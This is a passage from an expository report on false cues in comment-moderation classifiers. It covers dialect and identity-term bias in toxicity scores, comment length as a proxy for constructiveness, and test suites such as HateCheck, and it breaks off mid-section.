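Adding harmless examples does not help if raters label them as toxic. Sap and colleagues examined this problem for African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not limited to them. In late 2018, Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 0.06 and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 0.95, although speakers of the dialect understand the second sentence as harmless.

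Sap and colleagues used software that estimates a tweet's dialect from its words, and compared the estimates with raters' labels in two datasets. African American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the Davidson set, and 0.35 with "abusive" in Founta and others' set of about 100,000 tweets. Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each set and counted each one's errors by dialect.

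| Training set and dialect | Wrongly labelled offensive or abusive | Wrongly labelled "none" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, African American English | 46.3% | 1.1% | 94.3% |
| Davidson, White-aligned English | 9.0% | 7.9% | 87.5% |
| Founta, African American English | 26.0% | 4.2% | 81.4% |
| Founta, White-aligned English | 4.5% | 30.5% | 82.7% |

False positives were more than five times as common for African American English in both sets. The opposite error, labeling a problem tweet "none", was about seven times as common for White-aligned English. These differences don't show up in accuracy, which in the Davidson set was even higher for African American English, presumably because raters had called nearly all of those tweets offensive, so a classifier that did the same usually matched their labels.

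The pattern also appeared in tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. The classifier trained on the Davidson set rated tweets by African Americans as offensive 1.5 times as often as tweets by White users. This is evidence of bias only if the two groups' tweets were equally offensive on average, which the researchers assume.

The correlations alone cannot prove that the raters were at fault, because a keyword search could have selected unusually rude tweets in one dialect. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on 1,351 tweets, with five raters for each tweet in each condition. One group saw only the text, a second also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, and a third was told the author's likely race. Raters said that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of answers in the first group, 33.1% in the second and 30.1% in the third.

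The instructions for the second and third groups also explained that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and some raters may simply have followed that hint. Either way, the same tweets received different labels because the instructions differed, and a classifier trained on one set of labels would learn something different about the dialect than a classifier trained on the other.

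Raters' own views and experiences can also affect how they label comments. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) studied ratings of anti-Black language, African American English and vulgar words, and found that Perspective's scores matched the ratings of people with some identities and attitudes better than those of others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises the evidence as showing that raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives* surveyed 17,280 people and found that those who had suffered harassment were more likely to flag a random comment.

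In a random sample of 100,000 tweets, Sap and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.056) between African American English and Perspective's toxicity scores, compared with 0.31 and 0.45 in the two hate speech datasets. Most everyday tweets probably contain none of the words that wrongly raise scores, but the "his ass" example suggests that one such word can cause a very large increase.

### Missing context

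Telling raters who is speaking can correct the labels, but the classifier still receives only the text. Suppose a reclaimed slur appears in 100 short greetings with identical wording, and raters correctly label 70 as friendly and 30 as hostile. The classifier must give all 100 the same score, and the score that minimizes the training loss is 0.3. The friendly greetings then rank below most other harmless comments, even though every label is correct.

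### Irrelevant words and necessary words

Joshi, Pan and He (2022) argue in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that a classifier should ignore some of the words that mislead it, but not all of them.

In film reviews, the word "Titanic" may go with praise because search engines return positive reviews of famous films. The way the reviews were collected is a common cause that links the title to the label, and replacing "Titanic" with another title would not change a reviewer's opinion. The word "not" may go with negative reviews, but it is necessary for the right answer, since nobody can understand "not good" without it. It is not sufficient, because a model that treats every "not" as a complaint will misread "not bad at all".

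Joshi and colleagues express the difference as two probabilities. Applied to a word and the label "toxic", they are:

probability of necessity = P(comment stops being toxic if another word replaces this one | comment is toxic and contains the word)

probability of sufficiency = P(comment becomes toxic if this word is put in | comment is harmless and lacks the word)

The replacement can be any word that fits the context. "Titanic" has a low probability of both necessity and sufficiency, while "not" has a high probability of necessity and a low probability of sufficiency. The researchers call a feature spurious to the extent that it is not sufficient. They acknowledge that this definition is strict, since context can change the effect of almost any word.

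In one experiment, researchers trained a model to decide whether one sentence follows from another, then removed a feature from the model's internal representation. Accuracy changed little when they removed an artificial cue, two exclamation marks they had added. But it fell sharply when they removed information about how many words the two sentences shared, because the model needed that information in combination with other features.

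For toxicity, the identity word in "I am a gay man" is much like "Titanic". The same word can be necessary elsewhere, such as when someone uses "gay" to mean "bad". It is also necessary for the identity attack attribute, because a comment can't attack people for their identity without referring to it in some way. A classifier without access to identity words would stop penalising self-descriptions, but it would also miss some attacks on those groups.

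### Which kind is profanity?

Joshi and colleagues' test is easy to apply to swearing, although they do not discuss it. The table shows the answers most readers would probably give.

| Comment | Toxic? | With the swear word replaced | Still toxic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fuck you" | Yes | "Thank you" | No |
| "You're a fucking idiot" | Yes | "You're a complete idiot" | Yes |
| "This is fucking awesome" | No | "This is really awesome" | No |

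Removing the swear word would change whether the first comment is toxic, but not whether the other two are. Profanity is therefore partly a false cue and partly a real one. It is linked with toxicity partly because anger leads people both to swear and to insult each other, and collecting training comments by searching for profanity artificially strengthens that link. But swearing at a person is itself rude, and a classifier that ignored swear words could not distinguish "Fuck you" from "Thank you".

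Whether a swear word is a false cue also depends on how toxicity is defined. Jigsaw's raters could call a comment toxic merely for being rude, and some people find any swearing rude. For those raters, adding a swear word is sometimes sufficient to make a harmless comment toxic. A high score for "This is fucking awesome" therefore partly reflects a spurious cue and partly predicts such raters' judgments accurately. For the separate profanity attribute, the swear word is what the classifier should detect.

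Researchers could measure the mixture by replacing the swear words in a few hundred toxic comments, adding swear words to a few hundred harmless ones, and asking people to rate the results. If people no longer rated 30% of the toxic comments as toxic, the probability of necessity would be 0.3. A good classifier would need to learn which comments make up that 30%, which depends on whom or what the swearing is aimed at.

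### UNMASK

A word can be associated with toxicity in the training data without the classifier relying on it. In *UNMASK* (August 2026), Ravuru and Srivastava introduced an automated method that checks for both the association and the reliance. They tested it on Civil Comments with two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which they had trained further on about 269,000 labelled comments.

GPT-4o read batches of comments without their labels and proposed surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any comment. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checked the code. The researchers removed duplicates and faulty code, which left 223 of the 1,695 proposals. They then looked for patterns significantly more common with one label, confirmed the link on comments they had set aside, and kept the ten highest-scoring patterns.

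The researchers then tested whether the models used these patterns. They took comments that contained a pattern but did not have the label it predicted, and checked whether the models still predicted that label unusually often. The models did so for all ten patterns, which is the study's most direct evidence that the patterns cause false positives.

Finally, GPT-4o edited comments to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, without simply swapping in a synonym. The effect is the average change in the model's estimated probability of toxicity:

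effect = average of (probability after the edit − probability before the edit)

| Pattern removed | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory terms ("idiot", "stupid") | −66.8 | −65.6 |
| Ethnic, religious or racial group names | −52.1 | −51.0 |
| Terms related to racism or supremacy | −49.5 | −49.2 |
| Sexual orientation terms | −49.4 | −47.6 |
| Racial or ethnic identifiers | −48.5 | −47.8 |
| Social issues (racism, sexism) | −48.3 | −48.4 |
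| Mentions of race or ethnicity | −46.3 | −45.2 |
| Religious keywords | −43.0 | −42.6 |
| Frequent use of "you" | −39.7 | −40.1 |
| Interjections and exclamations | −24.3 | −28.4 |

The effects are in percentage points, so removing religious keywords from a comment that BERT scored at 0.90 would lower its score to about 0.47 on average.

Adding "Muslim" to a harmless comment would not necessarily raise its score by 0.43, because when a comment contained several of the ten patterns, the edit targeted them together. In a comment about "stupid Muslims", the drop recorded for the religious keyword would include the effect of removing "stupid". Ravuru and Srivastava therefore describe each figure as an upper limit on what the pattern contributes by itself. In a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, every pattern except interjections still affected BERT's predictions.

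The edits may also have made some comments milder. A human reviewer found that 49 of 50 edited comments kept their correct label, but the only labels were "toxic" and "not toxic". An edit that turns a vicious remark about a religious group into a general insult would keep the label "toxic" but justify a somewhat lower score.

The derogatory terms also raise a question about what counts as spurious. On film reviews, the researchers found that BERT did not rely on any of the 13 sentiment-word patterns they tested. They explain that such words correlate with the label because they are what the task measures. By that reasoning, "idiot" and "stupid" belong to the task of detecting toxicity, yet they had the largest effect in the table. They are closer to "not" than to "Titanic", so a classifier should use them but consider the context, so that it does not penalise the woman who quoted her parents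 calling her "very stupid".

### Newer architectures

BERT and RoBERTa relied heavily on identity terms, even though they are transformers pretrained on large amounts of general text and so should be much better at interpreting a word in context than Dixon and colleagues' convolutional network.

RoBERTa has the same basic design as BERT but more extensive general training. This helped on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where RoBERTa did not use three of the nine misleading patterns that BERT used. On Civil Comments, however, it used all ten, and the effects of the identity patterns differed from BERT's by less than two points. General training can teach a model what "Muslim" means, but the toxicity labels still reward it for treating the word as a sign of toxicity.

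Ravuru and Srivastava also report accuracy for the worst of 16 groups, formed by combining eight identities with the two labels. It was 59.0% for BERT and 55.7% for RoBERTa, although BERT's average accuracy was 92.6%. BERT's worst group was toxic comments that mentioned Christians, where its errors were missed abuse, so this gap is weaker evidence of false positives than it seems.

Klein's experiments, published in November 2026, examined the same question in larger language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. He left the models unchanged and trained small classifiers, called probes, on their internal representations. In one test, the probes learned to detect negative product reviews. Reviewers refer to themselves about equally often in positive and negative reviews, but Klein selected the training reviews so that "I" or "my" matched one label 90% of the time. Adding or removing a first-person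 reference then moved the scores of the most accurate Qwen probes by 11 to 22% of the gap between positive and negative reviews. When he trained the probes on a balanced selection, the effect mostly disappeared. The language model was the same in both cases, so the false cue came from the probes' training examples.

Klein also tried this on Civil Comments, with mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the cue. Only 13% of the automatic identity swaps in one direction and 29% in the other passed his quality checks, so this test provides little evidence about identity words.

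## Comment length as a stand-in for quality

A classifier can rely on comment length as a false cue, much as it can on identity words. The best evidence comes from constructiveness classifiers, which sites use to move comments up the page and which tend to favour long comments. There is less evidence on toxicity classifiers, but some of it suggests that they are harsher on short comments. A site that rewards constructiveness and penalises toxicity could therefore rank a short comment lower on both counts.

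### Length in toxicity classifiers

In the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues used to study identity words, toxic comments tended to be shorter than harmless ones. The researchers describe their convolutional networks as "sensitive to length", so when they added harmless text containing words such as "gay" to the training data, they balanced toxic and harmless examples within each range of lengths. Otherwise a network could have learned that long passages containing "gay" are harmless and still given a short comment such as "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. They found this step especially important, but did not report how the network performed without it.

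Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) found in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* that Perspective's bias on identity terms was larger in comments of under 100 characters. A short comment also contains fewer other words that could offset the identity term, so this finding doesn't prove that shortness itself raises the score.

A direct test would change a text's length but not its content. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) comes close. The researchers collected ChatGPT's responses to 20 prompts designed to produce insults. The responses averaged 20 words and a toxicity score of 0.478. They then repeated the text of each response 25 times, and the scores rose slightly. If Perspective had treated shortness as a strong sign of toxicity, the scores should have fallen. However, Perspective seems to have scored only the first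 501 characters, about four or five copies of a typical response, and a text that repeats an insult four times may reasonably look ruder.

The reasons to penalise short comments were clearer for two of Perspective's other attributes. "Unsubstantial" did so by definition. "Likely to reject" was trained on decisions by New York Times moderators, and the Engaging News Project's *10 things we learned by analyzing 9 million comments* reports that Times comments with fewer words were more likely to be rejected. Shortness was therefore a useful cue for predicting rejection, though the classifier may not have learned to use it.

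### Why good comments tend to be long

Diakopoulos (2015), in *Picking the NYT Picks*, compared 250 comments that Times staff had chosen as NYT Picks with 250 that they had not. The Picks averaged 127.2 words and the others 81.7, with standard deviations of about 70 words in both groups. If lengths were normally distributed, a random Pick would be longer than a random other comment about 68% of the time, so length alone would be a fairly weak guide to what the editors chose.

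The preference for long comments reverses an older preference for brevity, which editors of printed letters pages and radio producers held because space and airtime were limited. Diakopoulos suggests that longer comments may give people more room for thoughtful arguments, and his raters did find the Picks more thoughtful and better argued. But he did not compare Picks with other comments of the same length, so we can't tell from his figures whether the Picks were chosen for their length or for arguments that happened to need more words.

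Length is a much stronger cue in C3, the collection of Globe and Mail comments described earlier. Kolhatkar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between a comment's length in words and the constructive label. They add that the examples for their scale of comment quality show the same pattern, though they chose them before they knew how much length mattered.

Length does not always indicate quality. *Top Comment or Flop Comment?* (2020) tested a length-only classifier on Amazon product reviews. It did worse than random guessing at separating the more helpful half of the reviews from the less helpful half, because the two halves had similar average lengths. It did better when the researchers kept only the most helpful tenth and the least helpful tenth.

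### Good comments from the Times and bad ones from Yahoo

Before C3, researchers lacked a large set of comments individually labelled for constructiveness. In *Using New York Times Picks to Identify Constructive Comments*, Kolhatkar and Taboada (2017) instead used 15,079 NYT Picks as constructive examples and, as non-constructive examples, 15,950 comments from Yahoo News threads that raters had judged non-constructive as a whole.

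As with the earlier gaming forum and newspaper, a classifier can separate these comments by learning which site each one came from. A moderator had approved the Times comments, so they contained little abuse, and readers of the two sites were responding to different articles. The Picks were also nearly three times as long on average.

| Comments | Mean words, constructive | Mean words, non-constructive |
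|---|---|---|
| Training set: Times and Yahoo | 132 | 47 |
| Test set: The Globe and Mail | 100 | 24 |

The test set consisted of 1,121 comments from a third site, each labelled individually by raters. A classifier that had learned only which topics Times and Yahoo readers favoured would have done badly on it. One that had learned to favour long comments would still have done well, because the test comments had a similar gap in length. A classifier using only length features reached an F1 of 0.79, while the best classifier, which combined signs of argument, readability, personal experience and the number of named people and places, reached 0.84.

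Kolhatkar and Taboada concluded that NYT Picks make good training examples. A network trained only on Yahoo comments had an F1 of 0.71, compared with 0.81 for the same type of network trained on the mixed data. The conclusion is reasonable because editors chose each Pick individually, whereas the Yahoo labels described whole threads and must have been wrong for many comments. However, taking both classes from one site may also have narrowed the gap in length between them, which would lower the score regardless of label quality.

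*When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) describes a more extreme result with fake news in Urdu. The real articles in one dataset came from news websites and averaged 35 words, while the fake ones came from fact-checking sites and social media and averaged 117. A language model trained on this dataset labelled 99.7% of the articles in a second dataset as fake, although only half were. Articles in the second dataset averaged 160 to 170 words whether real or fake, so a model that equated length with fakery would have made this mistake.

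The evidence that the model relies on length is still incomplete. Cutting every article in the first dataset to at most 50 words lowered the model's F1 on that dataset only from 0.929 to 0.922, which suggests that it did not need most of the difference in length. Some of the cue remained, though, because longer articles were cut to exactly 50 words, which is still more than the average real article. The model may also have learned differences in style between the sources.

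### The C3 experiments

C3 avoids the problem of two sources, since all its comments come from one newspaper. Kolhatkar and colleagues trained classifiers on 80% of C3 and tested them on the remaining 2,400 comments. They gave simple classifiers one group of features at a time and compared them with three neural networks. The four length features were word count, sentence count, average word length and average number of words per sentence.

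The researchers also tested whether classifiers trained on C3 worked on the mixed Times and Yahoo comments, and vice versa. The table gives F1 scores for the most informative comparisons.

| Classifier | Trained and tested on C3 | Trained on C3, tested on mixed data | Trained on mixed data, tested on C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length features | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| biLSTM | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| BERT | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
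| CNN | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| All features | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Text quality features | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Words and phrases | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Argumentation features | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

A biLSTM is a network that reads a text word by word in both directions, and a CNN is a convolutional network like the one in Perspective's earlier toxicity model. On C3, four length features that require no understanding of the text did as well as BERT. Adding all the other features to these four made the result slightly worse.

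A correlation of 0.65 is compatible with an F1 of 0.93. Correlation measures how closely two variables follow a straight line, while a classifier needs only a cutoff that separates the classes well. Whether a constructive comment has 150 words or 300 affects the correlation, but a classifier with a cutoff of 50 words labels both comments constructive.

An F1 of 0.93 on C3 corresponds to agreeing with the raters on roughly 92% of comments. The professional moderator mentioned earlier agreed with them on 87 out of 100. That sample is small, so the difference may be due to chance, but four counts apparently predicted the raters' verdicts at least as well as an expert did. Some raters may have used length as a shortcut. If so, part of the false cue is in the labels, and a classifier can raise its F1 by copying it.

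Length features trained on C3 reached an F1 of 0.82 on the mixed data, close to BERT's 0.84, but that test is too easy because of how the mixed data was built, which made its constructive comments long. When the features were trained on the mixed data and tested on C3, F1 fell to 0.76, probably because the best length cutoff differs between sites. The midpoint between the two classes' average lengths is about 90 words in the mixed data but about 62 in the Globe and Mail comments from 2017. A classifier that learned a 90-word cutoff would miss many constructive Globe comments of about 70 words.

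Among classifiers trained on the mixed data and tested on C3, the one based on words and phrases did best, at 0.84. That is higher than the 0.82 the same kind of classifier scored when trained on C3 itself, perhaps because the mixed data contain about three times as many comments. A site without its own labels would do better with a classifier based on words than with one based on length, even though the C3 results alone suggest the opposite.

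### Errors on short and long comments

A good classifier's scores should correlate with length to some extent, because the correct labels do. Kolhatkar and colleagues therefore looked only at each classifier's mistakes on C3. They calculated the correlation between constructiveness score and comment length for these mistakes, and compared the average length of false positives (here, non-constructive comments that the classifier called constructive) with that of false negatives.

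| Classifier | Correlation with length, errors only | Mean length of false positives | Mean length of false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| biLSTM | 0.76 | 69 | 45 |
| Feature-based | 0.75 | 63 | 42 |
| BERT | 0.56 | 49 | 37 |
| CNN | 0.32 | 59 | 49 |

All four classifiers tended to overrate long comments and underrate short ones. The researchers conclude that many models "accidentally" learn to depend on length but CNNs do not, and they recommend CNNs for products that highlight constructive comments.

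The table does not support such a strong conclusion. On average, the CNN's false positives are 10 words longer than its false negatives and BERT's are 12 words longer, so the two models barely differ. A classifier that ignored length should have false positives about 76 words shorter than its false negatives, and its correlation with length should be negative. Its false positives would be a roughly random selection of non-constructive comments, which averaged 24 words in the 2017 Globe and Mail data, and its false negatives a similar selection of constructive comments, which averaged 100. The CNN's false positives are longer than its false negatives and its correlation is positive, so it too depends on length or on something closely tied to it.

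A classifier whose mistakes vary with comment length may not be using length itself. Long comments contain more of almost everything, including words such as "because" and "therefore", and a classifier that counted those words would make the same kind of mistakes. *Mitigating fix reversal* (2026), which concerns programs that look for security flaws in code, warns that a link between length and performance "does not directly establish" that a model uses length in place of the relevant information.

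Comparing pairs of texts would be more informative. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) does this for models that judge which of two answers is better:

length bias = accuracy when the longer answer is better − accuracy when the shorter answer is better

Researchers could run the same test on a comment classifier, using pairs of one constructive and one non-constructive comment. The result would be more relevant to ranking, because it would show how often a padded comment ranks above a good short one.

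### Max-pooling

Kolhatkar and colleagues attribute the CNN's lower correlation with length to a step called max-pooling. Their network has 384 filters, each of which responds to certain patterns of three, four or five consecutive words. A filter moves along the comment and produces a number for every position. Max-pooling keeps only the highest number from each filter, so the next layer always receives 384 numbers, whether the comment has 10 words or 500:

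output of a filter = max(response at position 1, response at position 2, …, response at the last position)

A fixed number of outputs doesn't remove information about length, however. When someone adds a sentence to the end of a comment, the old positions remain and new ones join them, so the maximum can rise or stay the same but cannot fall. Suppose a filter for three-word patterns has a 2% chance of a strong response at any position, independently of the others. The chance of at least one strong response in a comment with w positions is:

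1 − 0.98ʷ

A 20-word comment has 18 positions where a filter could respond strongly, and a 30% chance that it does so at least once. A 100-word comment has 98 positions and an 86% chance. If all 384 filters behaved like this, about 117 would respond strongly to the short comment and 331 to the long one. The next layer could estimate length from the number of strong responses almost as easily as from a word count.

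Max-pooling limits the effect of length. At 200 words the chance of a strong response is already 98%, so further words add little. Repeating a paragraph also has almost no effect, because the copy adds no new patterns. This could explain why the CNN's correlation is lower than the other models' but still positive.

The CNN result also conflicts with Dixon and colleagues' finding that their CNNs were sensitive to length. The networks in the two studies had different tasks and may have differed in design, but the conflict is a good reason not to assume that a CNN is unaffected by comment length.

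The CNN is not clearly the better choice in other respects either. After training on the mixed data, it scored only 0.72 on C3, below the length features and both of the other networks. Kolhatkar and colleagues suggest that the mixed labels were too noisy and that drawing each class from a different source caused a mismatch. But a simple word-based classifier trained on the same data reached 0.84. The CNN's filters may have picked up short phrases typical of Times or Yahoo readers, which would be useless on a Canadian newspaper's site. If so, the network relied less on length and more on another false cue. A CNN is a reasonable option for a site with several thousand labelled comments of its own, but probably not for one that has to borrow training data.

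### Readability scores

The text quality features did almost as well on C3 as the length features, with an F1 of 0.90. Kolhatkar and colleagues think this is partly because one of them, a readability score, is itself a function of comment length. The score comes from the SMOG formula, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs:

SMOG = 1.043 × √(30 × words of three or more syllables / sentences) + 3.1291

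As written, the formula measures how many long words a comment has per sentence, which usually increases with sentence length. It does not measure the length of the comment. A comment with six long words in two sentences scores 13.0. If the writer pastes it in twice, it has twelve long words in four sentences and still scores 13.0.

The software may not have followed the formula, though. Diakopoulos used the same measure and reports an average of 26.9 for NYT Picks and 20.7 for other comments. Solving the formula for the number of long words per sentence gives:

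long words per sentence = ((SMOG − 3.1291) / 1.043)² / 30

To get their scores, the Picks would need about 17 words of three or more syllables in every sentence, and the other comments about 9. Hardly anyone writes like that. But the counts would be ordinary if the software had treated each whole comment as a single sentence, with 17 long words in a comment of 127 words and 9 in one of 82. The score would then rise with the length of the comment, even if the added length came from pasting the same comment in twice.

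This explanation is a guess based on averages, but it would also explain why Diakopoulos found that people rated comments with higher SMOG scores, which should be harder to read, as more readable (a correlation of 0.40). He took this as support for the automatic score. If the score mostly counted the long words in a comment, the correlation would mean only that people found longer comments better written.

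The same problem may affect the later classifiers. Kolhatkar and Taboada calculated readability with a tool that Diakopoulos had helped develop, and the C3 experiments reused their features. Kolhatkar and Taboada's best classifier in 2017 left out the length features but included readability, so it may have used length indirectly. Anyone with the software could check this by comparing a comment's score with the score of the same comment pasted in twice.

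### Length learning in transformers

Transformers such as BERT have largely replaced the older designs, but they can also learn to rely on length. In *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks*, Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2023) trained the transformer RoBERTa to tell positive Yelp reviews from negative ones. Both kinds had similar lengths in the original data, and the model classified 98% of them correctly. The researchers then removed training reviews until every negative review had more than 127 tokens (words or parts of words) and every positive one had 127 or fewer.

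The retrained model correctly classified every test review whose length fitted this pattern and misclassified every review that broke it, such as a long positive one. It had apparently made no use of the reviews' content, although the content was enough to classify them. RoBERTa's larger version and two other transformers, Electra and BigBird, behaved the same way.

In real data, the lengths of the two classes usually overlap, so the researchers repeated the experiment with training sets that had different degrees of overlap.

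| Overlap in length | Accuracy on all test reviews | Accuracy where length fits the pattern | Accuracy where length breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% (original data) | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| 80% | 94% | 99% | 89% |
| 50% | 75% | 99% | 43% |
| 25% | 64% | 100% | 19% |
| 0% | 56% | 100% | 0% |

As the overlap shrank, accuracy rose on reviews that fitted the pattern and fell sharply on those that broke it. A developer who tested the model only on data like its training data would have seen it improve. When the researchers took the training set with 50% overlap and dropped all reviews outside the shared range of lengths, accuracy on the original test set rose from 75% to 98%, even though the model had fewer training examples.

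C3's place in this table can be estimated roughly from the length features, which misclassified about 8% of the comments. For two groups of similar size, that error rate corresponds to an overlap in length of about 15%. The true overlap is probably somewhat higher, because two of the four features describe words and sentences rather than the whole comment. Even so, C3 would be near the bottom of the table, where the Yelp model got at most a fifth of the exceptions right.

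The comparison suggests that BERT, despite its F1 of 0.93 on C3, could do very poorly on short constructive comments and long unconstructive ones. The comparison is imperfect because the link between length and label was artificial on Yelp, whereas a constructive comment often has to be long.

### Is length a fair sign of effort?

Some dependence on length is justified. A four-word comment can seldom offer evidence, a solution or a personal story, and someone who writes 150 words has usually made more effort than someone who writes five. In the terms of Joshi and colleagues, described earlier, length is partly necessary for constructiveness, because cutting a reasoned comment to ten words would often remove the reasons. But it is not sufficient, because adding empty sentences to a poor comment does not make it constructive.

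A classifier that ignored length completely might therefore lose useful information, and it would almost certainly do worse on C3, where the labels favour long comments. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) measured a similar loss for a training method that discards cues whose link with the label varies between data sources. On text like the training data, the method was between 2.2 and 11.7 percentage points less accurate than ordinary training. When the researchers reversed the false cues, it was between 6.9 and 58.1 points more accurate. A lower F1 on C3 may be acceptable if readers then see more of the good short comments.

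Reward models, which score the answers of language models during training, often give long ones higher scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026) sensibly proposes that length should make no difference when two answers are equally correct, without trying to make scores independent of length altogether. For comments, this would mean that a writer could earn a higher score by adding evidence but not by adding padding.

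Length has also become a less reliable sign of effort. Kolhatkar and colleagues warned in 2020 that people could trick a classifier that relies on length by writing long, low-quality comments. People had to write those comments themselves then, but anyone can now ask a language model to expand one sentence into a paragraph.

### A precise correction and a padded comment

The effect on a page is easiest to see with a classifier that uses only the number of words, n:

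constructiveness score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(n − 50) / 15))

This made-up classifier gives a 50-word comment a score of 0.5. Suppose an article says that a new bus service will cost $4 million a year, and a reader replies:

"The article gives the cost as $4 million a year. The council's budget, page 12, says $4 million over five years."

A 21-word comment corrects an important mistake. Another reader writes 84 words saying that they have followed the issue for some time, that people have different opinions, and that everyone should think about what matters to the community. A third writes 90 words insulting the council. The site ranks comments by constructiveness minus toxicity. The two polite comments each have a toxicity score of 0.02, and the insulting one has a score of 0.60.

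| Comment | Words | Constructiveness | Toxicity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction followed by the padding | 105 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Padding alone | 84 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| Insults | 90 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Correction alone | 21 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The correction ranks last, below the insults, and scores no higher than a typical thank-you note. Adding 84 meaningless words would move it to the top. Lowering the weight on toxicity, which helped the rude but reasoned comment about the bus timetable earlier, would not help here because the correction is not toxic. It ranks last because of its constructiveness score.

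Real classifiers also respond to content, so the effect should be weaker. But a ranking shows readers only the comments with the most extreme scores, so even a modest preference for length becomes more visible. In *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect*, Saltz, Jalan and Acosta (2024) used an experimental Jigsaw classifier to pick the ten most constructive comments on each of two Times articles. For one article, those ten were fewer than 1% of its 1,317 comments. The comments chosen for constructiveness were typically longer than those chosen for curiosity or personal stories and those shown in the site's own order, and some readers complained about the length.

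The classifier was a modified version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, so this was not limited to older designs. The selected comments may have been long because they were good. The researchers could have checked by asking people to rate the best short comments that the classifier had left out.

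## Testing for false cues and reducing them

A site can check a classifier for false cues before using it to rank comments. Ordinary tests rarely expose these cues. More useful tests change one feature at a time, compare groups of comments, or use comments from another source.

### Swapping one word

The simplest test uses sentence templates. Dixon and colleagues wrote short sentences with a gap for an identity term, some harmless ("I am a ___ person, ask me anything") and some toxic ("I hate all ___"). Filling the gaps with different terms gave them 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Only the term changes, so a good classifier should make mistakes equally often for every term. The researchers calculated the false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless sentences marked as toxic, for each term and added up the differences from the overall rate:

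equality difference = |FPR − FPR for "gay"| + |FPR − FPR for "muslim"| + … for all terms

A classifier with the same rate for every term gets 0. The same sum works for missed toxic sentences.

The test can also compare scores directly, without labels or a threshold. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, measured the difference in scores within each of 34 neutral pairs that differ only in the group mentioned. This method suits a site that sorts comments by score.

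Template tests cover only the words that someone thought to list, and their sentences are much simpler than real comments. Borkan and colleagues found that Perspective performed worse and less evenly across groups on real comments than on templates, although it did worst on much the same groups in both.

### HateCheck and SASS

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) extends this idea from single words to many kinds of sentence. It is a suite of 29 functional tests with 3,728 short texts, built after interviews with 21 staff members at organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests contain hateful texts, and the other eleven contain harmless texts that resemble them. Five annotators checked each text and almost always agreed.

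The table gives the share of harmless texts that two classifiers got right: Perspective's "identity attack" attribute in December 2020, with a threshold of 0.5, and BERT trained on the Davidson tweets described earlier.

| Harmless texts | Perspective | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Swearing that attacks no group | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| Neutral statements about a group ("I live with two…") | 84.1% | 20.6% |
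| Positive statements about a group ("I love…") | 54.0% | 21.7% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 28.4% | 39.5% |
| Replies that refer to hate speech | 18.4% | 29.1% |
| Replies that quote hate speech | 15.6% | 26.6% |
| Negated hate ("No … deserves to die") | 3.8% | 12.8% |

Perspective did much better on hateful texts, classifying 89.5% of them correctly. It was about 80% accurate for each of the seven groups in the suite, so comparing accuracy between groups would not have revealed that it flagged nearly half of the friendly statements.

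These figures do not measure error rates on real comments. Perspective flagged 84% of the texts that quote hate speech to condemn it, but the same attribute flagged only 21% of the replies in the study of expert counterspeech described earlier. HateCheck's texts average nine words, so a quoted insult makes up most of the text. Jigsaw may also have changed the model between the two studies.

A good result can also mislead, because a classifier can avoid false positives by flagging very little. SiftNinja, another commercial classifier, got every neutral and positive statement about a group right but caught only 9% of the hateful texts. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness. The suite also leaves out conversational context, and it tests for hate speech rather than toxicity. It labels "You make me sick" as non-hateful when the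 target is an individual, so a site testing a toxicity score would need to change some labels.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten more languages but omits reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of them. A site would have to write its own tests in those languages for reclaimed slurs, which are one of the most common sources of false positives.

*Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) introduces SASS, a smaller suite of 250 examples in ten categories. Eight categories contain hostility that is easy to miss, such as blackmail and sexual harassment. One contains harmless sentences likely to look toxic, and one contains neutral sentences. Perspective's F1 was 0.08, but the researchers had first tested many of the toxic examples on Perspective and kept those that scored below 0.5. They also labeled the examples themselves, and some labels are debatable.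 For example, they labeled "You shouldn't think that way" as toxic because it could be an attempt to make someone doubt their own mind.

In SASS, Perspective rated all 18 harmless examples with swear words as toxic, whereas in HateCheck it got 98% of harmless swearing right. This is probably because SASS tests the toxicity attribute and HateCheck tests identity attack. A site that combines several attributes should therefore test each one.

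### AUC within and across groups

Test suites usually need a threshold, which a site that sorts comments doesn't have. Borkan and colleagues proposed measures that work without one. They divide real comments into those that mention a group and those that don't, and then calculate AUC for different combinations:

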